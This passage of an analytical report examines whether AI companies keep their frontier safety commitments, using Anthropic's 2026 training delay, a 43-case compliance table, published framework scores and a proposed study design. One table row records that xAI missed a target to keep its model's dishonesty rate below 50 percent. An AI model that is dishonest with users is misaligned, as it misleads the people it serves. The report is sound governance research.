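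His figures measure lost time, but Anthropic said it delayed to improve its security and alignment. Six weeks could be valuable if the company used them to close a serious gap in its defenses. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because in his account of the delay Amodei did not specify what standard the company had to reach.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Many came from the teams that build its models. Moving them may prove a bigger sacrifice than the delay, and it makes the announcement harder to dismiss as publicity.

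### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind did

OpenAI also paused some Astra activities in August, but its framework gave it more reason to. The Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level.

A binding rule, or something close to one, led to a short, partial pause at OpenAI, while Anthropic chose a longer delay without such a rule. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had already built its model, while Anthropic put off starting a new one. OpenAI was also responding to the July breach at Hugging Face.

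In November, about a month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI announced its own embedded evaluators from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows them to publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The timing fits Amodei's theory of a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on others to copy it. But the White House accord had encouraged such steps before either announcement, so Anthropic's example may not have been the cause.

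*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". Wanting to slow down is an aspiration, however, and OpenAI can act on it without any rival's agreement only if it is willing to fall behind.

In October, Google DeepMind reported that its own tests had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research from Gemini 4 Argon. About a month later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold. The companies use different definitions, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Google's framework has had no clause on holding a model back since September 2025, and any delay in development at Google would also be voluntary.

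### Why Anthropic slowed down

Amodei says Anthropic delayed because the next generation of models needs better security and alignment than the company had. The threshold finding supports this explanation, because a company that expects AI to double its rate of progress has good reason to prepare before training a stronger model. But the policy allowed Anthropic to continue, so the finding alone does not explain the delay.

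Anthropic's shares had begun trading on November 19, eleven days before the essay, and a newly listed company might be expected to avoid bad news. The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or been reassured that Anthropic was managing its risks. One day's price change is weak evidence of what they thought of the delay, especially because rumors were spreading that the company had found new ways to defeat encryption. Amodei described the decision only as recent, so it is unclear whether Anthropic made it before or after the share sale.

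Public criticism may have mattered too. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei writes that many employees joined because of the company's responsible practices, so losing its reputation for responsibility could make hiring harder.

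Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that employees might expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators might also be able to check, if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

### Restraint without a rule

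The events of November offer some support for relying on discretion. Anthropic delayed a model, held back releases and reassigned staff, though no clause appears to have required it to. A rule that covered only the dangers foreseen in 2023 might not have required the better security needed now, while managers could respond to what they saw.

Discretion may also have made it easier for Anthropic to admit that it had met the threshold. As GovAI had argued, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny crossing thresholds. By November, meeting the threshold had few automatic consequences, and Anthropic announced that it had done so months before it had to. But the August report shows that weaker consequences do not guarantee candor. Anthropic gave the public a more reassuring account than its private estimate supported, and changed course only after METR had published its review.

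The argument against relying on discretion is that Anthropic can end these steps as easily as it began them. It may extend the training delay in January if it is not satisfied with its progress, but it will judge that progress itself. Amodei assesses the disadvantage of waiting by comparing Anthropic with rivals who are a few months behind or ahead, so a strong launch by one of them would increase the disadvantage of each further week. He also calls a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

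No competitor has yet tested Anthropic's restraint in this way, and in early December the delay was at most about a month old. A comparison with the rule that Anthropic gave up provides stronger evidence. The old policy would probably have barred further training until Anthropic had built protection against theft by states, however long that took. The voluntary delay lasts at least six weeks and has no published security standard. Anthropic chose to show more restraint than its current policy required, but probably less than the old policy would have required if the company had kept it and reached the same finding.

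## Whether the mix of clauses predicts compliance

If the kind of clause predicts compliance, companies should have kept their binding rules more often than they met their aspirations, especially when a launch, a rival or an approaching threshold made compliance difficult. The table lists 43 cases from 2023 to 2026, including some in which outsiders can't tell what happened. Each goal in Anthropic's roadmap counts as one case, and a promise that came up at two launches counts twice. "Rewritten" means "rewritten before it applied".

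The cases exclude competitor clauses because these are permissions, and a company that doesn't use a permission has neither kept nor broken anything. They also exclude the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, because twenty companies faced it at once and would outweigh the other cases.

| Clause | Kind | Pressure at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test every three months | Binding | None visible | Kept late |
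| Anthropic: use nearly the best methods of drawing out abilities | Binding (doubtful) | None visible | Kept in part |
| Anthropic: pause until safeguards are ready | Binding | Threshold near, rivals | Rewritten |
| Anthropic: write ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Binding | Threshold near | Rewritten |
| Anthropic: apply ASL-3 safeguards unless it can rule out the need | Binding | Threshold near, launch | Kept |
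| Anthropic: make a written case on misalignment risk | Binding (doubtful) | Threshold near | Rewritten |
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Binding | None visible | Kept |
| Anthropic: publish a sabotage report for each stronger model | Binding | Launch | Kept |
| Anthropic: send the officer's quarterly report to the board | Binding | None visible | Impossible to check |
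| Anthropic: share the unredacted report with 200 employees | Binding | None visible | Impossible to check |
| OpenAI: release only at a score of medium or below | Binding | Launches | Kept, later removed |
| OpenAI: test GPT-4o before release | Binding | Launch | Kept |
| OpenAI: halt development at Critical (Astra) | Binding (doubtful) | Threshold reached | Impossible to check |
| OpenAI: add misalignment safeguards before wide internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex | Binding (doubtful) | Launch | Breached (doubtful) |
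| OpenAI: review the framework every year | Binding | None visible | Impossible to check |
| OpenAI: publish a report on Deep Research | Binding (doubtful) | Launch | Kept (no deadline) |
| OpenAI: publish a report on GPT-4.1 | Binding (doubtful) | Launch | Never triggered (doubtful) |
| Google: publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Binding (doubtful) | Launch | Kept (no deadline) |
| Google: assess the updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | Binding | Launch | Impossible to check |
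| Anthropic: meet the ASL-3 standard on insiders | Decision right (doubtful) | Threshold near, launch | Rewritten |
| Anthropic: follow the amendment procedure, May 2025 | Decision right | Launch | Kept |
| Anthropic: delay in two competitor scenarios | Decision right | Threshold met | Never triggered |
| Anthropic: apply the AI research threshold, April 2026 wording | Decision right | Threshold near | Rewritten |
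| Anthropic: apply the same threshold, July 2026 wording | Decision right | Threshold met, outside review | Kept |
| OpenAI: leadership decides on GPT-4o | Decision right | Launch | Kept |
| OpenAI: release Astra only with sufficient safeguards | Decision right | Threshold reached, launch | Kept |
| OpenAI: the board may reverse a decision | Decision right | None visible | Impossible to check |
| Google: a governance body clears models past a threshold | Decision right | Launches | Impossible to check |
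| Meta: do not release a high-risk model | Decision right (doubtful) | Launch | Rewritten |
| xAI: be open about Grok 4's risks | Decision right | Launch | Kept (no deadline) |
| Anthropic: sixfold safety margin | Aspiration | None visible | Missed |
| Anthropic: "strongly consider pausing" | Aspiration | Threshold met | Met |
| Anthropic: seven roadmap goals | Aspiration | None visible | Five met, one late, one in part |
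| OpenAI: update the framework before any model is Critical | Aspiration | Threshold reached | Missed |
| Google: response plan "may involve" a hold | Aspiration (doubtful) | None visible | Rewritten |
| xAI: publish the final framework within three months | Aspiration | None visible | Late |
| xAI: dishonesty rate below 50 percent | Aspiration (doubtful) | Launch | Missed |

### Counting the outcomes

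| | Binding rules | Decision rights | Aspirations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept or met | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Late or in part | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Breached or missed | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rewritten | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Never triggered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible to check | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Fully kept, leaving rewrites out | 7 of 10 (70%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Fully kept, counting rewrites as failures | 7 of 13 (54%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |

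The kind of clause seems to matter a lot on the first count, where the best and worst kinds differ by 50 percentage points, but the gap shrinks to 16 points on the second. The first count is more useful for judging whether companies break their rules, while the second is more useful to someone who relied on Anthropic's pause rule in 2023, because that rule was gone by the time Anthropic announced that it had met its highest threshold.

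Reclassifying or leaving out a few cases could change either ranking. OpenAI's 2023 release limit counts as kept because it applied to every launch until OpenAI dropped it in April 2025, but no OpenAI model is known to have exceeded it. If that case counted as a rewrite, 6 of 13 binding rules would have been kept, the same as for aspirations. Leaving out Anthropic's roadmap would instead reduce the aspirations kept to 1 of 6.

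A company's closeness to a threshold predicts rewriting better than the kind of clause does. Of the 43 cases, companies rewrote the clause in five of the 12 where they were near a threshold or had reached it, and in two of the other 31. But all five were Anthropic's, so the pattern may be specific to that company.

Rewriting is also more common than the table suggests. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. The older versions contained 536 commitments, so about 43 percent were weakened, removed or moved. Most of these changes drew no public attention. Zhu used language models for the first round of coding and most of the checks, and no other person coded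 the text independently, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Why the raw rates mislead

A company automatically complies with a rule against releasing dangerous models while it has no such model. Anthropic complied with its pause rule in this sense for more than two years. Only five of the 19 binding cases restrict what a company may do with a model, while the rest require tests, reports or other procedures. Companies kept two of these five rules, though neither is known to have stopped a launch. They rewrote one and probably breached another, and outsiders can't check compliance with the last.

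Aspirations have the opposite problem, since a company can hardly fail to meet a vague one. Anthropic met its aspiration to "strongly consider pausing" when it paused, but it would also have met it by seriously considering a pause and then continuing. The three aspirations that companies missed all had a number or a clear point by which to act. This fairly exact wording made the failures visible, so the record of aspirations looks worse than it would if they had all been vague.

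The perfect score for decision rights on the first count means very little, because companies usually take the required steps in private. Changes to these clauses are also hard to see. Zhu compared each revision with the company's own account of it and found that the accounts did not fully identify 78 percent of the changes to governance clauses and 53 percent of the changes to clauses on what must follow from a test result. Zhu draws no conclusion from differences between categories, some of which are small, but this one suggests that outsiders miss more changes to decision rights than to pause rules. Some changes don't come with a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with a file that had the same version label but no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones.

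Companies also choose how to word their commitments. A company can sensibly bind itself to things it expects to manage and word uncertain research projects as goals, as Anthropic did with its Risk Reports and its jailbreak research, respectively. A good record on binding rules therefore partly reflects how well the company predicted its own behavior, and it doesn't show that the wording affected compliance.

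Differences in the companies' openness also distort the comparison. Anthropic accounts for 24 of the 43 cases and five of the seven rewrites. If rewrites count as failures, Anthropic fully kept 11 of 21 clauses and OpenAI 5 of 7. These rates don't show that OpenAI is more reliable, because Anthropic publishes its shortfalls and marked-up copies of most revisions, which gives critics more to find.

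The Seoul deadline avoids some of these problems because every signatory promised the same thing. According to the dates in Zhu's collection, ten of the twenty signatories had published a framework by the end of the French summit on February 11, 2025. xAI had published a draft, and NVIDIA's framework is dated six days after the summit. The other eight were still missing from METR's list in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that December. Companies under the same binding rule and deadline ranged from complying early to not complying at all, so something about the companies must matter besides the wording.

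### What scores for the documents can show

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt to grade the frameworks. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and scored all twelve published frameworks on each, from 0 to 100 percent. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

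Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers describe the benchmark as aspirational, so these scores don't mean that a typical company does only a fifth of what is feasible. A better guide to feasibility is what would happen if one company adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median. The possible gain is greatest in governance, where the best existing practices add up to 75 percent and the median is 20. Companies could copy such practices from one another fairly easily. For example, only Anthropic describes a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and only G42 has a formal management committee on AI risk. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.)

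A company outside the five leading developers scores best on 16 of the 65 criteria. The researchers suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out their promises. If so, some of the firmest clauses may come from the companies least likely to have to apply them.

The researchers warn that their scores measure documents, not conduct. A company could have good practices without publishing them, or fail to follow the commitments it publishes. They give Grok 4's missing model card as an example. They also note that Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework and that the final version, published a month later, no longer contained those thresholds. A high score therefore shows that outsiders have more to hold a company to, not whether the company complies.

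### The White House promises

The closest evidence about conduct comes from a study of the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage in the original text. They scored 16 companies using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all cases separately, agreed on 76 percent of them and settled the rest with their co-authors.

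The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed about a year later than most, scored lowest with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

The results also varied widely by promise:

- *Labeling AI-generated audio and images* had the highest average, 92 percent. Half the companies made no such content and satisfied the promise by default, but the others still averaged 84 percent.
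- *Rewarding outsiders who report flaws* averaged 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero.
- *Protecting model weights* had the lowest average, and eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in the main text. Only the lower figure is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, as Wang and colleagues report.

The results fit the idea that companies do what already suits their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government. This explanation is simpler than precise wording, which doesn't explain the pattern well. A reward for reporting flaws is a specific measure, yet half the companies showed no sign of offering one.

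Vague promises also made the scoring less reliable. The companies had promised to empower their safety teams and protect children, for example, and the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping those promises. They gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did other things that worked against the promise. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it was met. That would make compliance easier to judge, whether or not it made companies comply more.

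The study has two important limits. A company that did the work but published nothing about it scored zero. This probably affects security scores most, because companies can have good reasons to keep security work secret. The study also had no comparison with what the companies would have done without the promises, so a high score could mean that the promise worked or that the company was already doing these things.

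### Safety indexes and missing audits

For the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. The institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, although one reviewer thought its retreat from its pledge had undermined frameworks across the industry.

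| Company | Framework score, 2025 | White House score, 2024 | Safety index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind (Google for the White House score) | 20% | 77% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Not scored | 0.65 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | Not graded |
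| Cohere | 8% | 43% | Not scored |

Eight companies have both a framework score and a White House score, and the two rankings agree closely (rank correlation of about 0.86). This is the best evidence that companies with firmer documents also behave better. But publishing a lot raises a company's score in both studies, and large companies with many safety staff can do well on both without one score causing the other. The White House scores also date from 2024, before several of these companies had published a framework.

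A comparison within the index is less encouraging. The index grades frameworks separately from current harms, which include safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, but both got a C- for current harms, while Meta and xAI, which have frameworks, got a D- and an F respectively. This is only an indirect test, because current harms are mostly not the severe risks that frameworks cover. Still, it suggests that publishing a framework is a poor guide to how carefully a company runs its existing products.

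None of these studies examined the companies' internal practices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardized external audits exist. The affordance analysis of OpenAI's framework also rated only the text, so it doesn't show whether the company follows it.

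### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have used voluntary codes for much longer. The American Chemistry Council started its Responsible Care program in 1989, when chemical companies had a poor public reputation. Members promised to address environmental and safety concerns, but the program originally had no penalties for those that didn't.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, tested whether the program worked. It compared members with companies that had not joined, which is a great advantage over the AI studies. Lenox said the sample was 1,500 companies and that the analysis adjusted for plant size and products. Members reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation "is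 difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems that could lead to such a result. Companies with bad records may join to improve their image (adverse selection). Members may stop trying once they have the benefit of membership (moral hazard). And companies may profit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that codes arose only in industries the public thought unsafe or untrustworthy. Companies that join a code are therefore not a random sample, so simply comparing them with companies that don't join can mislead.

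Moral hazard is probably the most relevant of these to AI. A company gets much of the credit for a strict framework when it publishes it, but most of the burden of following it comes years later. Adverse selection fits less well, because the first companies to publish frameworks were among those that talked most about safety. The study also compared joining with not joining, so it can't show whether members would have done better under more exact rules. Its main lesson is that signing up to a code doesn't show that a company will improve.

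### Cost, visibility, law and culture

The cost of complying explains the table about as well as the kind of clause does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues in general terms that rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety, which pressures companies to weaken their commitments. The binding rules that companies kept required tests, reports and Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which were the most expensive of these but only moderately so. Anthropic removed the pause rule, which could have cost far more. But cost doesn't explain why xAI published its framework three months late or why Mistral published none, since writing one is cheap for a company that trains frontier models. Nor does it explain why Anthropic chose an expensive delay in November 2026. Cost seems to be a better predictor of which rules a company will rewrite than of which promises it will neglect.

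Companies might also be more careful with promises that outsiders can check. Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro report after weeks of criticism, and Anthropic announced its threshold finding soon after METR's reviews. However, the Seoul deadline was highly visible, and eight of twenty companies ignored it. Clauses that outsiders can check also can't be compared fairly with those they can't, because the outcomes of the latter are unknown, as they are for seven of the 30 binding rules and decision rights in the table.

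The effect of SB 53 is hard to judge so soon. *Motivating Management* (Thornton and Kagan, 2005) describes a survey in which most companies said that hearing about penalties against others had led them to review their own environmental programs. Penalties also reassured companies that competitors who cheated would probably be punished. That reassurance matters for safety frameworks because the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause rule was fear of careless rivals. But there do not yet appear to be any penalties under SB 53 for AI companies to react to.

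So far, the law has had a clearer effect on what companies write than on what they do. OpenAI left its halt clause out of the document that California enforces. In Zhu's sample, companies' accounts failed to fully identify 60 percent of changes before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent afterward. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78 to 72 percent. The sample has too few revisions for either difference to mean much. SpaceXAI also seems to have missed the legal deadline for its Grok 4.5 card, unless it had already published a report elsewhere.

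Company culture is the hardest of these explanations to test. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum did best on the White House promises, and all six met the Seoul deadline, which suggests lasting differences between companies. Written policies are a poor measure of those differences. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the treatment of whistleblowers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba was inconsistent with company policy. Observers also tend to infer a good culture from good conduct, which makes it circular to then explain the conduct by the culture. A company that takes safety seriously may both write firmer rules and follow them, in which case the mix of clauses would predict compliance without causing it.

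### A study that could separate the explanations

A useful study would follow each clause from the day a company published it, including any it later removed. Zhu's archive of 43 framework versions would be a good starting point. Before looking at any outcomes, two people would separately code each clause by kind, how burdensome it would likely be to follow, how easily outsiders could check it, and whether a law enforced it. The researchers would also measure company culture in advance, perhaps through anonymous staff surveys or records of how often safety objections had delayed earlier launches.

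They would then count only the periods in which a clause's condition had occurred or was close. Otherwise, a pause rule would count as kept in years when nothing could have triggered it. They would record keeping, breaching and rewriting a clause as separate outcomes, so that a company could not improve its record by amending a rule just before it would have breached it.

Two comparisons would provide most of the evidence. Comparing different clauses within one company would hold much of its culture constant, and comparing one clause across many companies, as with the Seoul deadline, would hold the wording constant. OpenAI's two frameworks allow a third comparison. If OpenAI complied better with the clauses found in both frameworks than with equally easy and visible clauses found only in the voluntary one, that would be decent evidence that legal force matters.

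Visibility is the easiest factor to test with an experiment. Each year, a regulator could randomly choose which clauses auditors will examine closely and announce the choice in advance. The auditors would also need to check a sample of the other clauses afterward, for comparison. If companies complied better with the chosen clauses, the prospect of being checked would be the likely reason.

Even a good design would need many more cases. To distinguish reliably between compliance rates of 50 and 75 percent, researchers would need almost 60 resolved cases of each kind, and more if the cases were clustered in a few companies. The table has between 8 and 13 of each kind. Illinois's yearly audits could provide many of the missing cases from 2028, but only if auditors also record the clauses that a company removed during the year. An auditor who checks only the current text would miss that a company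 had weakened a rule.
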